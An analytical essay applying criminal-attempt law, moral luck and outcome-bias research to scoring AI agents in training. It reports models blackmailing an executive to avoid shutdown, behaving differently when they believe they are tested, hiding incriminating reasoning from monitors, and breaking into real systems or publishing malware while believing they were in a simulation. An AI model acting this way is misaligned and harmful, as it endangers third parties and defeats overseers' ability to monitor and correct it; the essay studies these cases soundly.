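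Suppose instead that the agent wants the records gone, and that the folder, if real, holds the only copy. If the agent believes the folder is real, it is in the same position as Shivpuri with the snuff, and its deletion is an attempt under both the 1981 Act and Yaffe's account. Under Yaffe's Transfer Principle, a ban on destroying records also covers trying to destroy them, so it would cover this agent. Lord Reid would have disagreed, but the argument that persuaded Lord Bridge applies here too, because without the agent's intention, the command merely deleted some invented text.

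An agent that believes it is in a test is like a man who stabs a bolster knowing that it is a bolster. It plans to delete an invented folder, and if real records vanished, that would not be part of its plan. It is therefore not attempting to destroy real records, although a developer might still want to discourage the habit of typing such commands.

Excusing an agent in training because it believed it was in a simulation can alter what it will believe next time. Acquitting a defendant doesn't have this effect, though he may lie about what he believed. If the judge scoring its actions gives better scores whenever the agent concludes that it is in a simulation, training will favour whatever reasoning led to that conclusion, including bad reasoning. A developer who wants to allow the excuse should therefore ask whether the agent's evidence supported the belief, a test that English law doesn't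 apply to someone charged with an attempt.

An agent that is unsure is in the position of Lord Reid's grooms. Under Yaffe's rule, its deletion would count as an attempt if it happened on a real disk, but the same deletion, with the same thoughts behind it, would be excused in a simulation. The records are always missing in a simulation, so the rule would excuse every unsure agent that a developer trains there. That seems a good reason not to adopt it for training, whatever its merits in court.

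A risk-based standard copes with doubt more easily. Let $p$ be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that the folder is simulated. The backup is worth 1,000 units, so the expected loss from deleting it is

$$(1-p) \times 1000.$$

The table gives the results for the agent that wants the records gone, with illustrative values of $p$.

| Agent's view of the folder | $p$ | Attempt under the 1981 Act? | Attempt on Yaffe's view? | Expected loss |
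|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | Yes | Yes | 1,000 units |
| Unsure | 0.5 | Unclear | No, because it is simulated | 500 units |
| Simulated | 0.999 | No | No | 1 unit |

The last row shows how little room there is for error. If the burden of asking a person whether the folder is real is 0.01 units, the same as for the check in the original example, the expected harm from not asking is still a hundred times greater for an agent that is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation. Skipping the question makes sense only if $p$ exceeds 0.99999. The careless agent needed only 99% confidence because the folder had a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding the backup.

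### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured it by asking models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given a random test transcript and a random real one, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. So models could often recognize a test, but not nearly well enough to justify 99.999% confidence.

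Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" experiments, published in June 2025, show how a model's behaviour can vary with what it writes about its situation. Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email as agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair.

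In a follow-up, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4, which much newer models have since replaced, to consider before acting whether it was in a test or in real use. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. If these statements were sincere, the blackmail in the first group was an impossible attempt, because the executive it targeted didn't exist, while in the second group the model knew there was no real victim.

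The figures don't show that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail, because Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't assign beliefs at random. Something else in a run, such as how immersed the model was in the story, could have led it both to call the scenario real and to make the threat. The model may also have behaved better when it suspected a test because it had learned what testers want. Low scores for misconduct in obvious simulations could then teach it little beyond behaving well in such simulations.

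A model's statements about its situation may also be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. Still, a developer who bases a penalty on whether an agent wrote "this looks real" is relying on the kind of evidence that Astra has become better at withholding.

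The same overview reports that Astra keeps within its authorized scope better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is OpenAI's own comparison, and it doesn't measure how often Astra would attack an out-of-scope system in a simulated cyber exercise. Ordinary coding gives an agent far fewer opportunities for such an attack than an exercise that asks it to break into systems.

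A single model's rate can vary greatly with the test configuration. Mythos 5 affected real people or organizations in 21% of its runs in AISI's July exercise but began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, which started from a trajectory that had already led to an attack. Results also depend on whether safety filters are running, the instructions about scope, and whether the tester counts attacks begun, attacks completed or flags from a monitor. A developer comparing Astra with Sol would need to hold all of these fixed.

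### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

The rule about facts as believed also applies when the harm is real but the person is unaware of it. If Lord Bridge's man stabs what he takes for a bolster and it is his sleeping enemy, he has killed someone without intending to. Whether he was reckless or negligent depends on what he had been told about the bed and what he could see.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three similar cases on 30 July. In each exercise, the model had to find information hidden on a fictional network, and the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the environments, the models did have internet access, and they broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic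 found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed.

At the start, the models had a good excuse because they had reason to think that no real system was within reach. Anthropic had given them the false information, and these exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing target wasn't a clear warning. Anyone who would convict Shivpuri on the facts as he believed them should let the same principle count in the models' favour.

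The excuse weakened as evidence of reality accumulated, and each of the three models dealt with that evidence differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 broke into one company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognized that the system was real and carried on, so from then on it could not claim to be mistaken about reality. In two of the runs, though, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. (Anthropic says elsewhere in its account that the runs which continued did so on this assumption, which would make it true of all four.) This is a mistake about permission, like that of a security tester who believes that the owner has agreed to the break-in. It can also be an excuse, but here it is a much weaker one, because nobody had told the model that a real company had consented, and breaking into a real company is serious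 enough to justify asking.

Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and the software ran on 15 real systems. Early in that run, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. One reason was that it didn't recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections. Another was the date on the systems, 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.

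The date could not have been proof of that. Evidence makes a simulation more likely only if one would expect to see it more often in a simulation than in reality:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{simulated} \mid \text{date})}{\Pr(\text{real} \mid \text{date})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{simulated})}{\Pr(\text{real})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{date} \mid \text{simulated})}{\Pr(\text{date} \mid \text{real})}.$$

It was 2026, so a real system would almost certainly show that year. The last denominator is therefore close to 1, so the last fraction can't be much more than 1 and the date is almost no evidence of a simulation. A model that treats such a date as proof will conclude that it is in a simulation whenever it sees a correct clock after its training ends.

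A court that took Mythos 5's final belief at face value might find it only negligent. But that finding would be too lenient if the model had at any point recognized a serious chance that the registry was real and continued anyway, which is closer to recklessness.

Anthropic says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, and would probably have shown a human participant that the software was going somewhere real. This criticism departs from the rule of judging an attempt on the facts as the person believed them to be, but it fits a standard based on evidence, because the obstacles the model had to get past were a sign that it had left the exercise.

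The third model, an internal research model, also began by treating real systems as part of the exercise. It later noticed that the system it had broken into was unconnected to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped unprompted. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better to evidence that a target is real, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic also says that this model went further than it should have. It had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company before it stopped, so a developer who rewards stopping should also consider how soon the agent stopped after the evidence appeared.

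## Moral luck and the case for judging by results

The malicious software that Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's exercise ran on 15 real systems. That number depended on who happened to install the software, not on the model's choice. If nobody had installed it, the model's conduct would have been the same.

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of luck with a pair of drivers. Both are conscientious people who have forgotten to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail. One driver finds a child in the road and kills her, while the other finds the road empty. Most people would blame the driver who killed the child more. But that judgment conflicts with two other claims that look just as plausible:

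1. We may judge people morally only for what is within their control (the control principle).
2. Whether a careless driver kills anyone depends partly on things outside his control, such as where a child is standing.
3. A careless driver who kills someone deserves more blame than an equally careless driver who doesn't.

The drivers differ only in something neither of them controlled, so by the control principle they deserve equal blame. Anyone who disagrees must reject or restrict the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when it is correct to judge someone even though a significant part of what we judge depends on factors beyond that person's control.

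Legal practice and legal theory disagree about whether it exists. Almost every legal system punishes a completed crime more severely than a failed attempt, yet perhaps a majority of criminal law theorists think it shouldn't, according to Christopher (2004), in *Does Attempted Murder Deserve Greater Punishment than Murder?*

### Four kinds of luck

Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) distinguishes four kinds of luck that seem to affect our judgments. All four have counterparts in the backup example.

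| Kind of luck | Human example | Backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant: how an action turns out | Whether a child is in the road when the brakes fail | Whether copies of the records exist elsewhere |
| Circumstantial: the situations and temptations an agent meets | A man who would have collaborated with the Nazis moves to Argentina in 1929 | Whether anyone asks the agent to free disk space |
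| Constitutive: the agent's character and dispositions | Being timid or hot-tempered | The habits that training gave the model |
| Causal: how earlier events determine what the agent does | The chain of causes behind a decision | The parameters and the prompt that produce the command |

Nagel thought that the control principle, applied consistently, shrinks the area of legitimate moral judgment to an "extensionless point". Holding people responsible only for their intentions excludes luck in results, but intentions depend on circumstances, which are also a matter of luck. Khoury's *Moral Luck* describes two judges who are equally willing to take a bribe, only one of whom is ever offered one. We could hold both responsible for their corrupt characters, but neither controlled the genes and upbringing that shaped those characters.

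Under an unrestricted control principle, a language model could never be to blame for anything, because other people chose its training data, its scores and its prompts. The arguments about results are still useful to a developer, because many of them concern what we can learn from a result about the agent that produced it.

Bernard Williams, who introduced the expression "moral luck" in 1976, had a different concern. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may be very sorry about the death, but the driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, the thought that it would have been much better if *he* had acted otherwise. He may also want to do something for the family. Susan Wolf argues that taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions in this way is a virtue, even when one isn't to blame for them. (Williams later accepted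 that the control principle is built into morality, and concluded that we should care more about the wider question of how to live.)

Agent-regret suggests a way for results to matter without changing how much anyone is to blame. An agent that has destroyed the only backup should tell the owner and stop writing to the disk, in case somebody can still recover the files. An agent whose deletion did no damage has less to put right. A developer can train agents to respond this way by scoring what they do after a loss, without scoring the original deletion lower because of the loss.

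### Equal blame for equal conduct

Sanford Kadish's *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw* (1994) describes a man who stabbed his son in anger and pleaded guilty to what was in effect attempted murder. He served several months of a two-year sentence and was on parole when his son, who had been in hospital since the attack, died. Prosecutors then charged the father with murder, which carried life imprisonment or death. He had done nothing more to deserve the new charge, and a better surgeon might have prevented it by saving his son. Kadish compares punishing a crime more severely when harm results to halving the punishment for crimes committed under a half-moon. Joel Feinberg, whom Christopher quotes, called the practice "more arbitrary than rational".

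Enoch and Marmor argue in *The Case Against Moral Luck* that the control principle has so much intuitive support that its opponents bear the burden of proof. They think rejecting it requires very strong reasons, which its opponents haven't provided.

Enoch later drew a comparison with decisions outside morality. A basketball coach has to choose who takes the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chooses well depends on what she knows about her players, and a miss doesn't make it a bad choice. Enoch argues that we can judge conduct morally in the same way, and that we have reason to, because how well someone acted in their circumstances predicts their future behaviour better than the result does. That argument should appeal to developers, who train an agent in order to change its future behaviour.

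Matt Talbert (2024) compares two cases in which two assassins shoot a victim. In one, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other, it took both. Theories of causation disagree about the case in which each assassin contributes more to the death. But nobody who changed their mind about causation would then revise their opinion of how blameworthy the assassins are. Talbert infers that the size of someone's contribution to a death doesn't affect how blameworthy they are. The death itself then can't affect their blameworthiness either, since it could do so only through their contribution. Beckers, who holds that someone is to blame for an outcome only if they caused it, could reply that we still need a theory of causation to decide what the assassins are to blame *for*.

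Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the *scope* of a person's responsibility, which is what they are responsible for, from its *degree*, which is how responsible they are. If one driver kills a child and another would have killed her if she had been in his path, only the first is responsible for a death, but both are responsible to the same degree. Zimmerman thinks that people who believe in moral luck have confused scope with degree, and that only degree counts morally.

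Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gave the careless agent 0.00099 whether or not the records survived, so that number behaves like a degree in this sense. Scope still matters because somebody has to compensate the owner, so a developer who ignores the loss when scoring the agent will want to record it in the incident report.

### Blame that grows with the harm

Michael Moore starts from the observation that people feel more resentment toward someone who has hurt them than toward someone who only tried to, and feel guiltier when they have caused harm. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also denies that everything outside a person's control is luck in the ordinary sense. We call it luck when a freak wind deflects a bullet, but not when the bullet hits its target on a normal day, although the gunman had no control over the weather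 then either.

On Moore's account of luck, the agent that destroys the only backup can't blame the loss on bad luck. The odds were only 1 in 1,000, but it is not freakish for a large folder to contain a backup. Smith's test of normalcy implies the same. Moore's argument from resentment and guilt is less convincing. Agent-regret would explain why people feel worse about harm they have caused, and the wider scope of their responsibility would explain why victims single them out.

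Michael Otsuka holds that results can increase blame only for people who could have avoided blame altogether. A careful driver who hits a dog isn't to blame, but a reckless driver could have driven properly. He gambles with his own blameworthiness as well as the dog's safety, so he deserves more blame if he hits it. An agent that notices the possible backup and deletes the folder anyway makes the same gamble. If an agent never thinks of the backup, Otsuka's verdict would depend on whether it could have done so, which is also what mattered to Hart.

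In *Why the Successful Assassin Is More Wicked than the Unsuccessful One*, Leo Katz (2000) draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not merely feel that we are doing them. Katz reasons that if real achievements deserve more pride than imaginary ones, a real murder deserves more guilt than a murder inside the machine. By the same reasoning, deleting a real backup would be worse than deleting a simulated one, even if the agent believed both were real.

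However, someone can have less to be proud of and still deserve as much credit. The novelist in the machine produces no book, but if she makes the same choices and works as hard as a real novelist, her effort is just as admirable. In Zimmerman's terms, she is responsible for fewer things than the real novelist, but she is responsible to the same degree.

Katz's main argument tries to avoid intuitions about luck. It concerns three men who each poison five people, intending to kill them:

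- Michael's victims all die.
- Larry changes his mind after injecting the poison, and saves all five by killing a sixth person and using his organs.
- Stephen's dose turns out to be too weak, and all five survive.

Stephen is less wicked than Larry, because Larry killed somebody. If Larry is also less wicked than Michael, then Stephen must be less wicked than Michael, even though Stephen and Michael differ only in their luck.

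Anyone who thinks an attempt is as bad as a murder will object that Larry is worse than Michael, because Larry has done the equivalent of six murders. Katz answers with Larry Jr., who plans from the start to poison five people and then save them with the organs of a sixth. Larry Jr. intends only one death, so he is less wicked than Michael even if results don't count. He may differ from Larry only in deciding seconds before the injection instead of seconds after it, and Katz doubts that a few seconds can make much moral difference.

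But those few seconds include the injection. Larry injected five people intending them to die, and Larry Jr. never intended that. Someone who bases guilt on the choice to act has a principled reason to treat this difference as large. Katz anticipates this objection and answers that the injection is only one step in a long process, but this answer understates how much the injection matters to the five people who receive it. A sceptic about luck can therefore reject Katz's argument and continue to rank Larry below Michael.

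Christopher reports that Paul Robinson, who also defends punishing completed crimes more severely than attempts, found Katz's cases bizarre. Christopher then turns to a real case, *State v. Smith*, in which a man stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, wept, and drove him to a hospital. The uncle recovered. Christopher argues that Smith is less blameworthy than someone who walks away and leaves the victim to die. He is surely right, but the reason is what Smith chose to do after the stabbing, not that his uncle happened to survive. An agent that realizes its mistake and hurries to restore the files could earn a better score for the same reason.

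### The sneeze and the bird

People who disregard results when assigning blame usually accept that other kinds of luck affect it. Robert Hartman argues that this position is unstable. He compares three would-be murderers with the same plan. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird blocks the bullet, and Bulls-Eye fires and hits. If the sneeze makes Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target, the bird should make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. Those who refuse to count the bird should therefore refuse to count the sneeze. By similar steps, they would have to ignore whether a judge was ever offered a bribe and whether someone had a kind upbringing.

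Kadish would stop this slide at the moment of choice. Bad luck may present someone with a choice he would never otherwise have faced, but he still makes it, and we blame him for that. What happens afterwards adds nothing to what he chose. *Punishment for Criminal Attempts* (Bittner, 2008) notes that Andrew Ashworth draws a similar line, arguing for equal punishment only when the attempt is complete, as when the offender has already pulled the trigger. Other philosophers would blame Sneezy as much as Off-Target. That seems reasonable when she had firmly decided to kill, but blaming the man in Argentina as much as an actual Nazi collaborator seems much less so.

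Khoury suggests another way to separate luck that affects blame from luck that doesn't. He imagines a student who has sometimes driven home slightly drunk and reads about an equally negligent driver who killed someone. The student decides that he and the driver are equally to blame because they have the same negligent character. He knows that luck also shapes character, but this doesn't make his view inconsistent, because he never relied on the control principle.

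The moment of choice is harder to identify in a language model because its output varies from run to run. If a model skips the check in 40% of runs, that rate describes it better than any single run does. The student's view therefore suits models better than Kadish's does. Although a developer scores single runs, the purpose is to change how often the model skips the check.

### What a result is evidence of

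We seldom know exactly what a person intended or how determined they were. Success is some evidence of a serious, fully formed plan, so people may blame successful murderers more because they suspect a worse intention. On this argument, the result matters only as evidence. If we knew that a failed murderer and a successful one had been equally determined, we should blame them equally.

David Lewis, who compared our leniency toward failed attempts to a lottery, objected that success is weak evidence when better evidence is available. Suppose determined gunmen hit their targets 60% of the time and half-hearted ones 30%. A hit then doubles the odds that the gunman was determined, while a diary describing months of target practice might raise them a hundredfold. In Kadish's example, the father did not become more dangerous when his son died.

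Results can be even less informative about an agent. Imagine a developer who sees only the state of the disk after each run, and who thinks it equally likely that the agent is careless or careful. A careful agent always makes a perfect check, so a loss would prove that the agent was careless. But a careless agent avoids a loss 999 times in 1,000, so after one run without a loss, the probability that it is careless is still

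$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.999}{0.5 \times 0.999 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 49.97\%.$$

A developer who has the trajectory can see that the agent didn't check. A loss is then no further evidence of carelessness, since it depends on what the folder held and whether copies existed.

Results are still useful as evidence. If 20 unchecked deletions destroy two irreplaceable backups, the risk per deletion is probably higher than 1 in 1,000, because at that rate two or more losses would occur in only about one in 5,000 such batches. The developer should then raise the penalty for every unchecked deletion, including those that did no damage.

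### Verdicts on the lucky agent

The table compares the agent in the luck variant, which avoided causing a loss because other copies existed, with an agent that does the same thing and destroys the only copy.

| Position | Blame for the lucky agent |
|---|---|
| Kadish; Enoch and Marmor | Equal, because neither agent controlled whether copies existed |
| Zimmerman | Equal in degree, though only the unlucky agent is responsible for a loss |
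| Wolf | Equal, though the unlucky agent should do more afterwards |
| Evidential argument | Equal, once the trajectories show that neither agent checked |
| Moore; Hartman | Less |
| Otsuka | Less, if the unlucky agent could have avoided all blame by checking |
| Katz | Less, if his argument about murderers extends to carelessness |

An outcome-based penalty clears the lucky agent completely, which none of the positions that favour that agent does. It therefore gives results more weight than even these philosophers do, and is closer to the traditional law on recklessness. A court convicted a Pennsylvania man named Malone of second-degree murder after he killed his friend in a game of Russian roulette. Kadish points out that if the bullet had been in another chamber, Malone might have committed no crime.

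A developer who sides with Moore or Hartman also has to decide how much less to penalize the lucky agent. California sets the punishment for an attempt at half that for the completed crime, but the arguments about moral luck don't justify a half or any other specific fraction.

### Temptations a model never meets

Resultant luck is fairly easy to remove from training, because a judge can ignore what happened to the records and score the decision. Circumstantial luck is harder to remove, because a trajectory doesn't show what the agent would have done in a different situation.

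Training directly corrects only the misconduct that its scenarios bring out. Suppose one model deletes folders without checking them in 30% of tasks that involve freeing disk space, and another overwrites colleagues' work in 30% of tasks that involve merging documents. In real use, the two kinds of task are equally common and the losses equally large, so the models are equally dangerous. But the training set has 90 disk tasks and 10 merging tasks, so on average the judge will flag the deleting model 27 times and the overwriting model 3 times, which makes the deleting model look nine times as dangerous.

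The corruptible judge who is never offered a bribe is lucky because he keeps his reputation. A model that never encounters its temptation in training also scores well, but it keeps its bad habit. The deleting model has 27 low scores to learn from, while the overwriting model finishes training with its habit nearly intact, which harms the people who later share documents with it.

Giving both models the same tests doesn't remove luck entirely. If each of two models misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, and each goes through 1,000 test runs, the chance that a given model comes out clean is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. The chance that exactly one of the two does is

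$$2 \times 0.37 \times 0.63 \approx 0.47,$$

so nearly half the time one model will have a clean record and the other won't.

Zimmerman would treat the two corruptible judges alike, because the judge who never received a bribe offer would freely have taken it. On his view, that judge is as responsible as the one who did take a bribe, although he is responsible *for* nothing. Khoury objects that nearly everyone would have done nearly anything in some circumstances, so Zimmerman's view would make everyone both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. Nathan Hanna gives the example of Jenny, who grew up in an isolated utopia and never learned to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated in a place like Nazi Germany, but Hanna doesn't think she is as culpable as someone who did.

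A court can only guess what Jenny would have done. A developer can put a copy of a model into the situation and find out, as Anthropic did when it gave other models the same kind of starting point as Mythos 5. But Khoury's objection has a practical counterpart, since some prompt or other will probably make almost any model misbehave. The developer has to decide which situations matter, and one way is to estimate the expected loss in use:

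$$D = \sum_s q(s)\, m(s)\, L(s).$$

Here $q(s)$ is how often situation $s$ arises in use, $m(s)$ is the probability that the model misbehaves in it, and $L(s)$ is the resulting loss. A model that would misbehave only in situations nobody will ever put it in resembles Jenny and adds almost nothing to $D$.

If situation $s$ appears in training with frequency $f(s)$ rather than its real-use frequency $q(s)$, the developer can correct the totals by multiplying each flag by $q(s)/f(s)$. For the two models, disk tasks make up 0.5 of real use and 0.9 of training, and merging tasks make up 0.5 and 0.1. The corrected totals are $27 \times 0.5/0.9 = 15$ and $3 \times 0.5/0.1 = 15$, which match because the models are equally dangerous. This correction works only for situations in the training set. If the set had no merging tasks, the overwriting model would have no flags to multiply and would appear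 perfectly safe.

Philip Swenson argues that circumstantial luck need not be unfair, using an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alice comes across a drowning child and has a 90% chance of rescuing him. She will deserve 10 units of praise if she does and 90 units of blame if she doesn't, so her expected desert is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 90 = 0$. Claire meets no one on her walk, and her expected desert is also 0, so neither woman's walk gave her an advantage.

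The relative scores in training methods such as MOSAIC have a similar property. They add up to zero for any task, so a harder test doesn't lower a model's total. That may be fair to the model, but it doesn't protect users, because a model that has never been exposed to a temptation also has a total of zero and has learned nothing about resisting it.

Developers can hope that lessons carry over, so that a model that learns to look inside folders before deleting them also looks at documents before overwriting them. To find out, they have to keep some temptations out of training and test the model on them afterwards. If it fails, they can train on those temptations too, but they will need new ones for the next test.

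## How people and AI judges react to lucky outcomes

Resultant luck is easy to remove from training only if the judge can disregard an outcome it has read about. Psychologists distinguish two ways that people fail to do this. In hindsight bias, people overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. In outcome bias, they rate a decision as worse because it happened to turn out badly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists studies that found outcome bias in judgments of medical decisions, gambles, business decisions and footballers' performances. A judge who reads that the deleted folder held the only backup could make both mistakes by calling the loss foreseeable and scoring the deletion more harshly than an identical one that did no damage.

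### The same decision with two endings

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias in 1988, after five studies with undergraduates. The students read about medical decisions and monetary gambles, with all the relevant information that the decision maker had. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. Students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but their ratings were affected anyway.

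In one of the cases, a physician decides to perform bypass surgery on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated this case with a scale from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one). The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. In a later wave of the survey, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The death lowered the rating, but both groups still approved of the decision on average. The stated risk of dying was apparently 8% in the successful version and 2% in the fatal one, so people gave the higher rating to the more dangerous operation.

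How much an outcome matters also depends on what people are judging. In experiments published in 2008, Fiery Cushman varied what a character believed, what she wanted and whether harm followed. Participants relied mainly on her beliefs and desires to judge whether she acted wrongly, but their judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether she had caused harm.

Cushman found that people judged a man who tried and failed to kill a rival more leniently if the rival died anyway of another cause than if he survived. In this case, the man sprinkles poppy seeds on the rival's food, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to them, and the rival dies of an allergy to hazelnuts that were also in the meal. If judges of AI agents react the same way, an agent that tried to destroy a backup but lacked permission would get a milder penalty if the disk happened to fail on its own that evening.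 Cushman's explanation is that people who learn of a harm look for its cause, which here is the hazelnuts rather than the man.

People also punish bad luck when real money is at stake. In 2009 Cushman and colleagues published a "trembling hand" game, in which one player divides $10 with another by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually gives a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die can give any result. The second player sees the choice and the result, and can then add to or subtract from the first player's earnings. The choice of die affected these responses, but the accidental result also had a substantial effect. A player who chose the fair die could therefore lose money for rolling a selfish split. Comparison with control conditions suggested that people hold others accountable for such accidents when those others had at least some control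 over the allocation.

Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found in 2019 that much of the effect of luck on moral judgment depends on how researchers present the cases. When each participant judged only one agent, lucky or unlucky, outcomes affected judgments of wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. When the same participants judged both agents, the vast majority called them equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. Outcomes still affected judgments of punishment more than the other judgments. A developer who gives each trajectory to a separate judge is using the setup that produced the stronger effect.

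### Error, inference or teaching

Outcomes may simply distort people's judgment. Baron and Hershey suggested that knowing the result makes the arguments on one side of a decision more salient. A patient's death, for example, brings to mind the arguments against surgery. If this explanation is right, people should reject the influence of outcomes when they think about it, and that influence should shrink when they see both the good and the bad outcome. Both predictions held, though less strongly for judgments about punishment.

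Kneer and Machery explain the effect as an inference instead. People who read about an accident conclude that it must have been likely, and therefore that the agent was negligent. This can be sensible. Suppose a judge doesn't know whether folders like the deleted one hold an only backup one time in 10 or one time in 1,000, and considers these rates equally likely. The judge's estimate of the risk is then about 5%. A loss is a hundred times more likely at the higher rate, so after one loss the estimate becomes

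$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.001^2}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.001} \approx 9.9\%.$$

The judge has learned something about folders that the agent didn't know when it acted. If the judge uses the new figure to decide how careless the agent was, it is blaming the agent for not knowing the future.

This explanation implies that outcomes should stop mattering once everybody knows the odds, which doesn't fit all the evidence. Outcomes still mattered in the surgery case, which states the risk of death, and in the trembling hand game, where players could see which die the other player had chosen. Some readers of the surgery case may have doubted the stated risk or suspected that the surgeon had missed a warning sign, but it is hard to see what a bad roll could reveal about a player whose choice of die was already known.

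Justin Martin and Cushman have argued that punishing accidents is a useful habit because it teaches people to be more careful. This would explain why outcomes affect punishment more than they affect judgments of wrongness. It would also explain why control matters in the game, since there is no point in teaching people a lesson about something they couldn't have changed. It also explains why punishment remained sensitive to outcomes when Kneer and Machery's participants saw both cases.

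The explanations are compatible, and the evidence seems to require more than one. The inference explanation accounts well for judgments of wrongness and blame when the odds are vague, while the teaching explanation accounts better for punishment. Neither gives a developer much reason to judge an AI agent by outcomes, because the developer can read what the agent knew and did beforehand, unlike a parent who often sees the broken vase but not the carelessness that led to it.

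### Blaming the robot that got lucky

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer tested whether people judge machines the way they judge humans. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was described as an employee, a company or an AI robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In the harmful version, a dry season left the fertilizer undiluted and many people fell ill, while in the lucky version heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

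Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame. When Jarvis didn't know, participants blamed the employee and the company more if people fell ill, which is the usual effect of outcomes. They blamed the robot less if people fell ill, whether or not it knew. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

The statistical evidence for the reversal is weak. The difference in blame between the robot's two outcomes had p = 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and p = 0.078 when it didn't. Neither value is below 0.025, the threshold after a standard correction for two comparisons. Each of the twelve groups had only about 43 people, and everyone read the same basic story. The study gives much stronger evidence (p < 0.001) that outcomes affect blame differently for different kinds of agent, but this doesn't prove that the effect reverses for robots.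 A larger replication with several stories would help test that.

Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when a machine does real damage, people look for a human who is "really" responsible, and so they play down the machine's part. When nothing happens, they don't need to find that person and can blame the robot freely. Another possibility is that people blame the lucky robot to teach it to be careful, but after actual harm they aim the lesson at the humans behind it. A variant of this idea is that people want to make an example of somebody, which wouldn't work with a robot because unplugging it won't deter other robots.

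If the effect is real, it would matter for training on human ratings, because people would give an agent worse scores for dangerous conduct that did no damage than for the same conduct that hurt someone. Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot trained on such blame could come to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming people.

People want to punish machines as well as blame them. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the small amount of research on this. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that participants wanted to punish AI systems for harm but thought punishment could only reform the system and was unlikely to work as retribution or deterrence. In an earlier experiment, participants gave up some of their own reward to reduce that of a computer program that had cheated them, although they later recognized that money meant nothing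 to it. Someone who grades an agent's trajectories could have a similar impulse, and the score would then reflect the grader's anger as well as the agent's conduct.

### What is known about AI judges

There is no direct evidence on outcome bias in AI judges of agent trajectories, although researchers have tested these judges for many other faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures twelve biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position, but not outcome bias or hindsight bias. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds faults specific to trajectories, such as failing to notice that an agent called a tool that doesn't exist. The fault closest to outcome bias in this literature is "fallacy oversight", which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as ignoring errors in the reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct.

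The evidence on hindsight is mixed. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) tested GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models on software engineering dilemmas. Hindsight had the largest effect of the eight biases, with an average sensitivity of 35.3%. The average for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, was 5.9%.

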